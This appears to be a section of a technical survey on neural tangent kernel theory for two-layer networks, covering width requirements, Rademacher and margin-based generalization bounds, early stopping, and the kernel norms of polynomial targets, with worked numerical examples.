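Zhu's November 2026 theorem is an end-to-end Lean version of the Gram-matrix argument. It assumes that the activation is bounded and differentiable, with a bounded slope that changes at a limited rate. Tanh and the sigmoid meet these conditions, but the ReLU does not. Training adjusts both layers but leaves each neuron's bias at its random initial value. The neurons start in pairs with output weights +1 and −1.

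The theorem also assumes that λ₀ is positive, which depends on the initial distribution. For example, if every tanh neuron started with zero weights and bias, the kernel would be the matrix of inner products x_i·x_j, which has a zero eigenvalue whenever n exceeds d. Gaussian weights avoid this if no two inputs are parallel, although Zhu's Lean proof does not include a proof of that fact. For random inputs on the sphere, Zhu estimated λ₀ at 0.048 to 0.066 for 16 inputs in 8 dimensions and 0.054 to 0.086 for 32 inputs in 16 dimensions.

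Under these assumptions and two explicit conditions on the width, with probability at least 1 − δ, continuous-time training has a unique path and the squared error at time t is at most ‖y‖² exp(−λ₀t/2). The rate is half that of Du and colleagues because Zhu's proof allows the smallest eigenvalue to fall to λ₀/4.

For tanh, labels ±1 and inputs of length 1, the conditions amount to about

256n² ln(8n/δ)/λ₀² neurons for concentration and 450,000n⁴/λ₀⁴ for drift.

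For 16 examples and δ = 0.01, these formulas give the widths mentioned earlier, about 200 million and at least 2.5 × 10^15. For 32 examples, they give 390 to 900 million and 1.0 to 5.5 × 10^16, depending on λ₀. The drift condition contains n⁴ instead of n⁶ because a smooth activation has no switches. Zhu can therefore bound the change in every entry of the Gram matrix with certainty, and use n times the largest change instead of the sum of n² changes.

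The table shows how the widths split into the two parts, without constants and logarithms.

| Result | Setting | Neurons for concentration | Neurons to keep the features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU, squared loss, any labels | n²/λ₀² | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi; Song and Yang | inputs that look random | n²/d for both parts together | included at left |
| Daniely | random inputs and labels, hinge loss | n/d | none, if output weights are large |
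| Ji and Telgarsky | ReLU, logistic loss, labels with margin γ | 1/γ⁴ | 1/γ⁸ |
| Zhu | tanh, squared loss, any labels | n²/λ₀² | n⁴/λ₀⁴ |

While writing the proof in Lean, Zhu noticed that the usual estimate of v in the matrix Bernstein inequality is very loose. It multiplies R² by the number of terms, as if every pair of neurons always fluctuated by the largest possible amount in the same direction. For one pair of tanh neurons this gives 4n², which is 1,024 for 16 examples and 4,096 for 32. Simulations with 400,000 random neurons estimated the true value as about 20 for 16 examples and 34 for 32.

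The width needed for concentration is nearly proportional to v, so using the true value of v instead of 4n² lowers the estimate. To keep the initial Gram matrix within 0.3 of its limit, the estimated width falls from 400,000 to about 8,900 neurons for 16 examples, and from 1.7 million to about 16,800 for 32. Over ten random draws of the inputs, the estimate fell by a factor of 36 to 53 for 16 examples and 94 to 121 for 32. The reduction grows with n because 4n² quadruples when n doubles, while the true value of v rises much less.

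The sharper inequality is proved in Lean, but the ratios are numerical estimates. The convergence theorem also needs a deviation much smaller than 0.3, about λ₀/2. Both widths are larger at that deviation, but the reduction is similar, with 0.55 to 1.4 million neurons instead of 33 to 61 million for 16 examples. Zhu has not yet added the sharper term to the convergence theorem. Doing so would leave the total width near 10^15, because that figure comes from the drift.

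### When the width is too small

These widths are all sufficient, but a much narrower network might also work. Ji and Telgarsky's Proposition 5.4 gives a width that is too small for the argument. It uses four points from an exclusive-or (XOR)-type classification task. Up to scaling, their first two coordinates are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for the positive class and (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the negative class, and all four points share the same other d − 2 coordinates, each +1 or −1.

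At each of the four points, a neuron's input is a shared part, which is Gaussian with standard deviation √(d − 2), plus or minus one of the neuron's first two weights, which have standard deviation 1. If the shared part is larger in magnitude than both weights, the neuron is active on all four points or on none. For a given neuron, the chance that this condition fails is below 2/√(d − 2). So if m is at most √(d − 2)/4, then with probability at least one half all neurons meet the condition, and the frozen-switch network is linear on the four points. The two positive points have the same midpoint as the two negative points, so no linear function can be positive at both positive points and negative at both negative points.

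For d = 1,026, this rules out networks of up to 8 neurons. Ji and Telgarsky prove a margin of at least 1/(60d) on this data, so the required width grows at least like 1/√γ. Their theorem requires a width that grows like 1/γ⁸, and the true requirement could lie anywhere between the two. The lower bound applies only to the initial tangent features. Four well-chosen neurons can compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which classifies all four points correctly, so a narrow network might still learn the task by moving its weights far enough.

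In other cases no width is enough. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, study networks with two hidden layers of random, untrained ReLU neurons followed by a linear output. They ask when such a network can separate two entire classes of inputs, possibly unbounded, and not just finite samples from them. In one of their examples, the positive class is two horizontal strips, with x₂ between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, and the negative class is a strip with x₂ between −1/2 and 1/2. All three strips start at x₁ = 0 and extend infinitely to the right.

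When x₁ is large, the sign of a neuron's weight on x₁ determines whether the neuron is active, so the network is linear there, apart from a constant. The point (T, 0) lies midway between (T, 1) and (T, −1), so for large T the network's output at (T, 0) is the average of its outputs at the other two points, and has the same sign as those outputs whenever they agree. Random ReLU networks of any fixed width and depth therefore fail with probability 1. Two neurons with chosen weights succeed by computing |x₂| − 3/4, but their weights on x₁ are exactly zero, which has probability 0 under a Gaussian draw.

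Liu and Yang's positive result assumes there are no such shared directions. Each class must be a finite union of closed convex pieces, with a positive distance between any two pieces of opposite classes. For each such pair, they collect the directions that lead from the negative piece to the positive one, together with their limits. This set must not contain both a direction and its opposite. Two sufficiently wide random ReLU layers then separate the classes with high probability.

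The width that suffices for each layer grows with the square of the set's Gaussian width, which is the average, over Gaussian vectors g, of the largest inner product of g with a direction in the set. This square is at most r, the dimension of the space that the directions span. The factor multiplying it can be exponentially large in other quantities, such as the number of pieces. The concentration argument accounts for the whole width, because the features stay fixed after initialization.

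The dependence on the Gaussian width cannot be improved in general. For one family of cone-shaped classes, each layer needs at least 375 neurons to succeed with probability 3/4 when r = 1,000. With fewer, the layer is too likely to map two points of opposite classes to the same output, and no later layer can separate them.

Much smaller networks were enough in Liu and Yang's experiments on data made of four ellipsoidal pieces in an XOR pattern in 1,024 dimensions. At a squared Gaussian width of about 0.5, layers of 16 and 24 neurons separated the classes in at least 95 percent of 200 random draws for r = 32 and r = 512. At a squared width of 3, the layers needed 56 and 256 neurons.

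## How does a bound on the norm become a bound on the number of examples?

The widths in the last section guarantee a low loss on the training examples but not on new inputs, since networks that wide can also fit random labels. A proof about new inputs has to show that the trained network belongs to a family of functions too small to fit random labels. In the lazy regime, this family consists of all networks whose weights lie within some distance B of their initial values.

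### Matching random signs

Rademacher complexity, the measure of how closely a family can match noise, now takes its usual form, with one random sign ξ_i for each of the n training inputs instead of one for each neuron. The complexity of the family is

Rad = (1/n) E[max over f in the family of Σ ξ_i f(x_i)].

A single function has complexity 0, because on average its values agree with the signs as often as they disagree. A family that can produce every pattern of ±1 on the n inputs has complexity 1.

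A standard theorem connects this quantity to new inputs. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and its slope is at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the examples, every function in the family satisfies

expected loss on new inputs ≤ average loss on the examples + 2·Rad + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The inequality holds for all functions in the family at once, so it also covers the one that training picks after using the examples.

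Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, bound the complexity of networks near their start. Freeze the switches, and write φ_i for the list of all m·d tangent features of input x_i. The output at x_i is then the initial output plus the inner product of φ_i with the weight change U. The initial output is a fixed function, so on average it contributes nothing to the match with the signs. What remains is the inner product of U with Σ ξ_i φ_i. If U has Frobenius norm at most B, this is at most B times the length of that sum. The random signs make the features partly cancel, so the average length is at most √(Σ ‖φ_i‖²). Each ‖φ_i‖² is the share of neurons active on x_i, about 1/2. Therefore

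Rad ≤ (B/n) · √(n/2) = B/√(2n).

Neither the width m nor the dimension d appears in the bound. For B = 10 and n = 10,000, the complexity is at most 0.071. With probability at least 0.99 (δ = 0.01), the loss on new inputs then exceeds the training loss by at most 0.19. With a million examples, this limit falls to 0.019.

A real ReLU network needs a correction for flipped switches. If no neuron moves farther than R, and the initial weights have standard deviation κ, the lemma adds

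2R²√m/κ + R√(2 ln(2/δ))

to the complexity, and multiplies B/√(2n) by a factor that approaches 1 as the width grows. Since R shrinks like 1/√m, the added terms also vanish, but slowly. With R = 10/√m and κ = 1, they come to about 2 for 10,000 neurons, which makes the bound useless, and to 0.023 for 100 million.

The distance B is known only after training, but the theorem requires a family fixed in advance. Arora and colleagues therefore apply it to B = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and use the smallest of these integers that is at least the actual distance. This adds only a logarithmic term to the bound.

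### The distance that gradient descent travels

For the linearised model with squared loss, the distance has an exact formula. Let Z be the matrix whose columns are φ_1, …, φ_n, so that H = ZᵀZ is the Gram matrix at initialisation. Start from a weight change of zero and an output of zero. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the vector of remaining errors by (I − ηH), so after k steps the errors are (I − ηH)^k y. The next step moves the weights by ηZ(I − ηH)^k y. Adding up all the steps gives a geometric series, in which the sum of η(I − ηH)^k is H⁻¹. The total movement is ZH⁻¹y, and its squared length is

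yᵀH⁻¹ZᵀZH⁻¹y = yᵀH⁻¹y.

No shorter change fits all the labels, because any other solution adds a component perpendicular to the features.

For the two inputs 60 degrees apart, the infinite-width matrix H^∞ has eigenvalues 2/3 and 1/3. If both labels are 1, the label vector lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 2/3, so the squared distance the weights move is 2/(2/3) = 3 and the distance is 1.73. If the labels are 1 and −1, the label vector lies along the other eigenvector, so the squared distance is 2/(1/3) = 6 and the distance is 2.45. The weights move farther when these similar inputs have different labels.

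Arora and colleagues prove that a wide ReLU network with small initial weights travels at most slightly farther than √(yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y). Put this distance in place of B and double the complexity, as the theorem requires. After enough steps to fit the examples, the expected loss on new inputs is then at most

√(2yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y/n),

plus a term of order √(ln(n/(λ₀δ))/n), where λ₀ is again the smallest eigenvalue of H^∞. For labels ±1 the same expression bounds the share of new inputs that the network misclassifies.

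One can compute this bound from the examples before training. If the labels come from a target function of kernel norm M, we can also use the bound to estimate how many examples are enough to learn that function. The target fits the labels, and gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest kernel norm, so the square of that norm, yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y, is at most M² for any number of examples. About 2M²/ε² examples then bring the main term of the bound down to ε. For ε = 0.1, that is 20,000 examples when M = 10, and 800 for a linear target with coefficients of length 1, whose kernel norm is 2.

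The conditions are severe. The width must be polynomial in n, 1/λ₀ and 1/δ, and κ must be at most of order λ₀δ/n. For λ₀ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this limit on κ is one millionth, up to a constant factor.

### Random labels and real ones

No method can predict random labels better than chance, so a correct bound cannot be small for them. When the labels are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the expected value of yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y is the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of H^∞. The diagonal entries of H^∞ are all 1/2, so the eigenvalues add up to n/2. Given this total, the sum of reciprocals is at least 2n, with equality when every eigenvalue is 1/2. Using this expected value in the bound gives at least √(2 · 2n/n) = 2. The loss never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information, however large n is.

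In 2019 Arora and colleagues tested the formula on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR. They took two classes from each, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images, and randomized varying shares of the labels in both sets. They then trained the hidden weights of a network with 10,000 neurons until the loss stopped changing. The formula gave clearly different values for true and random labels, and its value rose with the share of random labels, closely following the measured error. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors of H^∞ with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. Gradient descent also fitted the true labels faster, as the factor (I − ηH)^k predicts.

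These were easy two-class problems, and the network was far narrower than the theorem requires. The experiment supports the formula as a measure of difficulty but does not test the guarantee.

### Sample sizes from the margin

Classification requires only the correct sign, so the margin can replace the exact fit. Suppose target weights of norm 1 put every example on the correct side by at least γ₁. Scaling them by 1/γ₁ makes every output at least 1 on the correct side, so 1/γ₁ can serve as B. The bound 1/γ₁ is never larger than √(yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y), because fitting the labels ±1 exactly is a stricter condition. For the two inputs with opposite labels, the two bounds are equal, and the margin is 1/2.45 = 0.41.

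Ji and Telgarsky turn their training theorem into a test bound by way of q, the size of the logistic loss's slope. At a misclassified input q is at least 1/2, so the error rate is at most twice the expected value of q. They bound the complexity one neuron at a time. If no neuron moves farther than ρ, it is at most ρ√(m/n), with no extra term for flipped switches. Since ρ is 4λ/(γ√m) in their theorem, the width cancels. For a margin γ under their per-neuron condition, the error rate is at most

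2ε + 16(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/(γ²√n) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Reaching error ε thus takes about 1/(γ⁴ε²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. The constants are large. With γ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.01 in the formula, bringing the whole bound down to 0.12 takes about 49 billion examples.

Stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once needs far fewer examples, about 1/(γ²ε). The weights at each step do not depend on the next example, so the loss on that example is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new inputs, and the proof needs no complexity measure. The distance inequality bounds the sum of these losses. A concentration inequality for such sequences then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the expected values of q is at most 4 times the sum of the observed values plus 4 ln(1/δ). With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 53 million examples guarantee an average error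 rate of at most 0.1 over the steps of training.

Much of the difference between the two algorithms comes from the proofs. The γ⁴ arises because √m times the per-neuron bound is of order 1/γ², while the whole weight matrix moves only about 1/γ in Frobenius norm. Ji and Telgarsky note that a complexity bound for smooth losses would lower the count to 1/(γ⁴ε), with large constants. Li and colleagues report that Lei and colleagues have since used a tighter complexity bound to lower the count for gradient descent on shallow networks to about 1/(γ²ε) as well. On the XOR-type data from the last section, any classifier that uses the infinite-width kernel needs on the order of d² examples. The margin there is at least 1/(60d), so 1/γ² is also of order d², and the power γ² cannot be improved in general.

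The margin bounds also give no useful guarantee for random labels. The smallest margin cannot exceed the average one, and for random labels the squared average margin of the best weights of norm 1 has expected value 1/(2n). By Markov's inequality, γ₁ is at most √(5/n) (0.07 for 1,000 examples) with probability at least 0.9. The count 1/(γ²ε) is then at least n/(5ε), which is more than the n examples available whenever ε is below 0.2.

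### Why the distance from the start matters

The initial weights have a much larger norm than the change needed to reach the target weights. For d = 100 and m = 10,000, their Frobenius norm is about √(md) = 1,000, while the linear target needs a change of norm 2. With n = 10,000 examples, B/√(2n) is about 7 if B is the distance from zero and 0.014 if B is the distance from the initial weights. The distance from zero also grows with the width, even if training leaves the weights unchanged. The proof can use the distance from the initial weights because they are drawn independently of the examples.

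Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) make the same point for deeper networks in *Generalization in Deep Networks*. In an untrained network, the gap between training and test error is of order 1/√n at any width. But the product of the squared Frobenius norms of the weight matrices grows at least like m^(L−2) for L layers of width m, up to logarithms. With five layers, a network ten times as wide has a product about a thousand times as large. Any measure built on that product therefore gets worse with width even without training.

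They also measured the distance in trained networks with four hidden layers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distance stayed flat or fell as the width grew, apart from a slight rise at very large widths, and it increased with the share of random labels. It also grew with the number of examples n, at a rate between n^0.25 and n^0.4 for clean labels. If the two-layer formula B/√(2n) applied to these networks, the bound would shrink only at a rate between n^(−0.25) and n^(−0.1). At the slower rate, halving the bound would take 1,024 times as many examples.

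But the formula does not cover them. Nagarajan and Kolter prove a complexity bound independent of the width, up to logarithms, only for deep networks with linear activations, and leave the ReLU case open. For shallow networks, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) groups neurons by how far they move, so that one of the main steps depends on the width only logarithmically. It also proves lower bounds on the complexity.

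### The cost of a random initial output

Arora and colleagues shrink the initial weights to make the initial output negligible, but networks in practice start with an output of ordinary size. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analyse the effect of this initial output under the squared loss. Training a very wide network from an initial output f₀ towards a target f* gives the same error as training from zero towards f* − f₀, so the random function f₀ becomes part of what the network must learn.

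That function, f₀, is very rough by the standards of the kernel. It can be written with tangent features by using the initial weights, but their norm, √(md), grows without limit as the width m grows. Chen and colleagues prove that if d is at least 2, no representation of f₀ has a finite norm in the infinite-width limit. They use a scale s, where s = 0 requires a finite mean square and s = 1 requires a finite kernel norm. With probability 1, f₀ meets the requirement for every s below 3/(d+1) and for no s at or above it.

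However smooth f* is, the mean squared error then falls no faster than

n^(−3/(d+3)).

They prove this lower bound for noisy labels and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and a nearly matching upper bound for more general inputs. If training starts from zero, the error for a target of finite kernel norm can fall at a rate of n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)). For d = 10, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 80 times as many examples from a zero start and about 21,500 times as many from a random one.

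Paired initialisation, also called mirrored, avoids this problem because the network's initial output is zero. In experiments with artificial data in 5 and 10 dimensions, the error of mirrored networks fell faster with n than that of ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues recommend mirrored initialisation for this reason. They also conclude that the kernel description must miss something about ordinary networks, because these do well on images with hundreds or thousands of input coordinates, where the predicted error barely falls as n grows.

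The network's initial output is much less of a problem in classification with a margin, because the target weights only have to overcome it. In Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, it affects the sample size only through a logarithm.

### Noisy labels

The formula √(2yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y/n) assumes that training fits every label, and the bound becomes much weaker when even a few labels are wrong. Suppose 2 percent of the labels are random, so about 1 percent are wrong. The calculation for random labels then applies to the random part alone, whose variance is 1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04. The expected value of yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y is at least about 0.04 · 2n, so the bound is about 0.4 or more for any number of examples, even though a good classifier would be wrong only about 1 percent of the time.

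Stopping training early is one way to limit how much noise the network fits. After k steps, gradient descent has fitted a share 1 − (1 − ηλ)^k of the labels' component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Noise spreads over all eigenvectors, while a learnable target lies mostly along those with large eigenvalues. When training has fitted 99 percent of one component, it has fitted less than 5 percent of a component whose eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller. Stopping at that point keeps most of the target and leaves out much of the noise.

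Early stopping also removes the need for a positive λ₀, since training ends before it fits the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves, without assuming λ₀ is positive, that gradient descent on deep ReLU networks attains the best possible rate for kernel methods. If the target has a finite kernel norm and nothing more is known about the eigenvalues, the excess squared error is of order 1/√n after about √n steps.

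The right stopping time depends on the smoothness of the target, which is unknown in practice. The discrepancy principle, a rule from the theory of inverse problems, stops training when the mean squared training error falls to the noise variance σ², which is the error a perfect estimate of the target would leave. But the average of n squared noise values fluctuates by about σ²/√n, which can hide the small improvements that matter late in training. Later versions therefore use only the error in the directions that gradient descent would have fitted by some time T, and compare it with σ² times the number of such directions, divided by n. If T is badly chosen, they stop too soon.

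Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, require the condition to hold for T = t, et, e²t and so on up to n, where t is the current step. The rule needs no validation data, and it also chooses the width by trying increasingly large networks until a second condition holds. They prove that the resulting predictor attains the optimal rate for every target of finite kernel norm, both for random features and for two-layer networks in the lazy regime, and that the rule doesn't need the target's smoothness as an input. The network theorem assumes a smooth activation, a paired start and a known noise variance, although one can also estimate the variance from the data.

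The experiments used kernel models, not trained networks. On synthetic data and a dataset of concrete strength, the older rule tended to stop too early and varied more between runs. For networks, the condition on the width contains a factor of (ln n)⁸, which is more than 5 million for n = 1,000, so the theorem describes rates for very large samples and gives no practical width.

A network can fit the noise and still predict well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2024) proves that this can happen in the lazy regime. The inputs are distributed uniformly on the sphere, and the labels are bounded but may be noisy. For any bounded target and any ε, if the sample size, network width and input dimension are large enough, there is a training time at which the training error and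 the excess error on new inputs are both at most ε. In high dimension a new input is nearly perpendicular to most training inputs, so fitting one noisy label has little effect on the output elsewhere.

A norm bound cannot explain benign overfitting, in which a network fits noisy labels and still has small error on new inputs. Fitting the noise takes a squared distance of order n, so B/√(2n) does not shrink as n grows. Park and colleagues avoid complexity measures and compare the trained network with an imaginary copy that trains on the whole distribution of inputs instead of a sample. They need the dimension to grow, if only logarithmically, and they cite several proofs that benign overfitting fails when the dimension stays fixed.

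## Which functions can be represented with small weights?

Learning a target function of kernel norm M takes about 2M²/ε² examples, so the lazy regime guarantees fast learning only for functions whose norm is small. Arora and colleagues bound the norm for powers of a linear function. Suppose the labels are

y = α(β·x)^p,

where α is a number, β is a fixed vector, and p is either 1 or an even number. Then the distance √(yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y) that gradient descent travels is at most

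3p|α|‖β‖^p

for any number of examples. The distance for a sum of targets is at most the sum of their separate distances, so the costs of several such terms add up. A target Σ α_j(β_j·x)^(p_j) costs at most 3 Σ p_j|α_j|‖β_j‖^(p_j). Such a target is itself a two-layer network, with powers as activations, and its cost does not depend explicitly on the dimension d.

### Where the bound comes from

For inputs of length 1, the tangent kernel depends only on t = x·x′, and it has the power series

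K = t/4 + (1/2π)(t² + t⁴/6 + 3t⁶/40 + …).

Each power t^p is itself a kernel, whose features are all the products of p input coordinates. With two coordinates and p = 2, these are x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁ and x₂². The function (β·x)² is linear in them, with weights β₁², β₁β₂, β₂β₁ and β₂², and the norm of these weights is ‖β‖². If the series contains t^p with coefficient c_p, each feature is √c_p times as large, so the weights must be 1/√c_p times as large to give the same function. The norm of (β·x)^p is therefore at most ‖β‖^p/√c_p.

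For p = 1 this gives 2‖β‖, the exact norm found earlier. For p = 2 it gives √(2π)‖β‖², or about 2.5‖β‖², while the theorem's bound is 6‖β‖². For p = 10 the constant is 14.4, while the theorem's is 30. The theorem is looser because Arora and colleagues replace all the coefficients with one simple formula.

An explicit displacement map achieves the value for p = 2:

v(w) = √(2π)(β·w)β.

To check this, let x be an input of length 1 and write z = w·x. Then β·w equals (β·x)z plus a term that is independent of z and has mean 0. Since E[z·1[z > 0]] = 1/√(2π), the infinite network computes (β·x)². The constant map 2β, which represents a linear target, moves each neuron along β or −β depending only on the sign of its output weight. Under the map for (β·x)², the direction also depends on w. A neuron with output weight +1 moves along β if β·w > 0 and along −β otherwise, so the output rises whether β·x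 is positive or negative.

The same calculation covers any quadratic function xᵀAx with a symmetric matrix A. The map v(w) = √(2π)Aw represents it, at a norm of 2.5 times the Frobenius norm of A. Arora and colleagues instead split A into its eigenvectors and add up the costs, which gives 6 times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. The two can differ widely. If A is the identity matrix, the function is constant on the unit sphere, and for d = 100 the map has norm 25, while adding up the costs gives 600. (Their example lists the number of examples as proportional to the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. But that sum bounds the norm, so the number of examples grows with its square.)

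For a cosine, the Taylor series has only even powers once the constant is removed:

cos(β·x) − 1 = −(β·x)²/2 + (β·x)⁴/24 − …

Adding up the norm bounds for the terms gives 3‖β‖ sinh‖β‖. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, grows like half the exponential function, so the total is 3.5 for ‖β‖ = 1 and about 1,100 for ‖β‖ = 5.

### The hidden dependence on dimension

In any dimension, these bounds seem to let a network represent quadratic functions with weights nearly as small as those for linear ones. This is consistent with the d² examples that any kernel classifier needs on the XOR-type data, because a function with ‖β‖ = 1 hardly varies on a high-dimensional sphere.

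If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere, β·x is typically about 1/√d in size, so (β·x)² is about 1/d. For d = 100 it averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. A constant prediction of 0.01 already has an error below 0.1, so reaching that error doesn't show that a network has learned the target.

Scaling the function to a standard deviation of 1 means multiplying it by about 72, which raises its norm from 2.5 to about 180. At ε = 0.1, the rule 2M²/ε² then gives about 6.5 million examples. The linear function β·x needs a factor of only √d = 10, so its norm becomes 20 and the rule gives 80,000 examples. In general, the number of examples grows like d for a linear target of ordinary size and like d² for a quadratic one.

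The bound is worse for cosines. For β·x to be typically about 1 when d = 100, ‖β‖ must be about 10, and the bound 3‖β‖ sinh‖β‖ is then about 330,000. Part of this comes from adding the norms of the terms in the power series. Different powers of β·x use separate features, so one can instead add the squares of the norms and take the square root, which gives about 66,000 with the exact coefficients. The growth with ‖β‖ is still exponential.

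### The eigenvalue rule

A general formula covers all these cases. Any function on the sphere splits into parts f₀ + f₁ + f₂ + …, where f_k is a polynomial of degree k that is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. Mathematicians call these parts spherical harmonics. For example, (β·x)² splits into its average 1/d, which has degree 0, and the remainder (β·x)² − 1/d, which has degree 2. The tangent kernel treats all directions alike, so it has a single eigenvalue μ_k for all harmonics of degree k. If ‖f_k‖² is the mean square of f_k over the sphere, the kernel norm M satisfies

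M² = Σ ‖f_k‖²/μ_k.

This is the limit, as the number of examples grows, of a formula for the training set. If λ_i and v_i are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H^∞, then yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y = Σ (v_i·y)²/λ_i. In both versions, a part of the target that corresponds to a small eigenvalue requires larger weights.

The power series shows how small the eigenvalues are. Counted once for each independent harmonic, they add up to the kernel's value at t = 1, which is 1/2. In high dimension, the harmonics of degree k receive a share of about c_k of this total, where c_k is again the coefficient of t^k. There are about d^k/k! independent harmonics of degree k, and they divide the share equally. Therefore

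μ_k ≈ c_k·k!/d^k,

and a degree-k function of ordinary size has a norm that grows like d^(k/2). The table gives the values for d = 100.

| Degree k | Independent harmonics | Eigenvalue μ_k | Norm of a function with mean square 1 | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0025 | 20 | 400 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 178 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 4 | 4.4 million | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 13,000 | 1.7 × 10⁸ |

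For (β·x)² with ‖β‖ = 1, the rule recovers the norm √(2π), up to a correction that vanishes as d grows. The table also shows why a bound without d can be correct. The mean square of the degree-2 part of (β·x)² is about 2/d² and the eigenvalue is about 1/(πd²), so d cancels in their ratio.

The rule assumes inputs spread evenly over the sphere. Real data usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and a target that depends on the directions of large variation can be represented with much smaller weights than those in the table.

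### Why the odd degrees are missing

The eigenvalue for degree 3 is exactly zero, and so is the one for every higher odd degree. The switch of a neuron explains this. One can write 1[w·x > 0] as 1/2 + sign(w·x)/2, except at w·x = 0, so the infinite network computes

½E[v(w)]·x + ½E[(v(w)·x) sign(w·x)].

The first term is linear. In the second, replacing x with −x flips two signs, which cancel, so this term is even. Every function that tangent features can represent is therefore linear plus even, and the same argument applies to a finite network of any width. The target (β·x)³ is odd, so such a network can at best fit the target's linear part. In high dimension, that leaves 40 percent of the target's mean square unexplained.

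Training the network beyond the lazy regime does not help, because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 is also linear plus even. Adding a bias does help. Allen-Zhu and colleagues fix the last coordinate of every input at 1/2, which adds 1/4 to the inner product s of the remaining coordinates. Expanding (s + 1/4)⁴ produces a term in s³, so the kernel's t⁴ term now contributes a cubic term. With β acting on the remaining coordinates, the norm of (β·x)³ becomes at most 6.1‖β‖³. Their class of targets therefore includes sines and tanh. They point out that the result of Arora and colleagues covers only activations that are linear or even.

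### The XOR data worked out

The XOR-type data come from *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020), and Ji and Telgarsky call them the noisy 2-XOR distribution. The label depends only on the first two coordinates, which are (±1, 0) for the positive class and (0, ±1) for the negative class. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. Dividing every coordinate by √(d − 1) gives inputs of length 1.

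The label is the quadratic function (d − 1)(x₁² − x₂²) of the scaled input. Its matrix A has two non-zero entries, d − 1 and −(d − 1), so its Frobenius norm is √2(d − 1) and the kernel norm is at most about 3.5(d − 1). Dividing the function by this norm gives target weights of norm 1 with a margin of about 0.28/d. The corresponding map moves each neuron in the direction (w₁, −w₂, 0, …, 0), with no upper limit on the distance.

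Ji and Telgarsky need a map whose length never exceeds 1. They therefore divide the plane of a neuron's first two weights into four regions, according to which weight is larger in magnitude and what sign it has:

- If w₁ is larger in magnitude, v(w) is (1, 0, 0, …, 0) for positive w₁ and (−1, 0, 0, …, 0) for negative w₁.
- If w₂ is larger in magnitude, v(w) is (0, −1, 0, …, 0) for positive w₂ and (0, 1, 0, …, 0) for negative w₂.

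This rounds the direction (w₁, −w₂) to the nearest axis. To calculate the margin, we use a positive input with x₁ = 1/√(d − 1) and x₂ = 0. Neurons in the two regions where w₂ dominates move at right angles to the informative part of the input, so they contribute nothing. Each neuron with a dominant positive w₁ has a mirror image with the signs of its first two weights reversed. If both neurons are active, or neither is, their contributions cancel. The pair contributes 1/√(d − 1) to the margin only when the original is active and the mirror image is not.

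The informative coordinate decides the switch only if the input from the noise coordinates lies within w₁/√(d − 1) of zero. That input is nearly a standard Gaussian, so the chance is about 0.8w₁/√d. The margin is the product of this chance and the size of the informative coordinate, both of order 1/√d. Averaging over w₁ gives a margin of about 0.225/d for large d, which is 80 percent of the margin of the unrounded map.

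Ji and Telgarsky prove the simpler bound 1/(60d), which is about 13.5 times smaller. The dependence on d is the same, but their width formula contains 1/γ⁸, so using the smaller bound increases that factor by 13.5⁸, or about a billion. The data set has 2^d points, so if the training set contains nearly all of them, d is about log₂ n and the margin falls only as 1/log₂ n.

With a margin of order 1/d, stochastic gradient descent needs about d² examples, up to logarithms, to reach a constant error rate. Wei and colleagues prove that no predictor built from the kernel can succeed with many fewer. Their bound covers the NTK of both layers at any relative scale of the two. Below a small constant times d² examples, with high probability over the sample, every function

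f(x) = Σ b_i K(x_i, x)

misclassifies at least a constant fraction of new inputs, whatever the coefficients b_i.

The proof compares four inputs that share the same noise coordinates. Let P be the sum of f over the two positive inputs and N the sum over the two negative ones. A classifier that is right on all four has P > 0 and N < 0. But adding the outputs at opposite points cancels most of the effect of the informative coordinates, so P and N both equal 2q to within an error of order (1/d) Σ|b_i|, where q depends only on the noise.

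We still need to show that q is usually larger than this error. The kernel's quadratic part has about d² features, which are the products of pairs of noise coordinates. With fewer than about d² random examples, the examples' feature vectors are nearly independent, so the terms of q cannot cancel one another. The mean square of q is then at least of order Σb_i², and Σb_i² ≥ (Σ|b_i|)²/n, so q is typically at least of order Σ|b_i|/√n. When n is well below d², this exceeds the error, so P and N have the same sign for a constant fraction of the noise patterns, and f misclassifies at least one of the four inputs.

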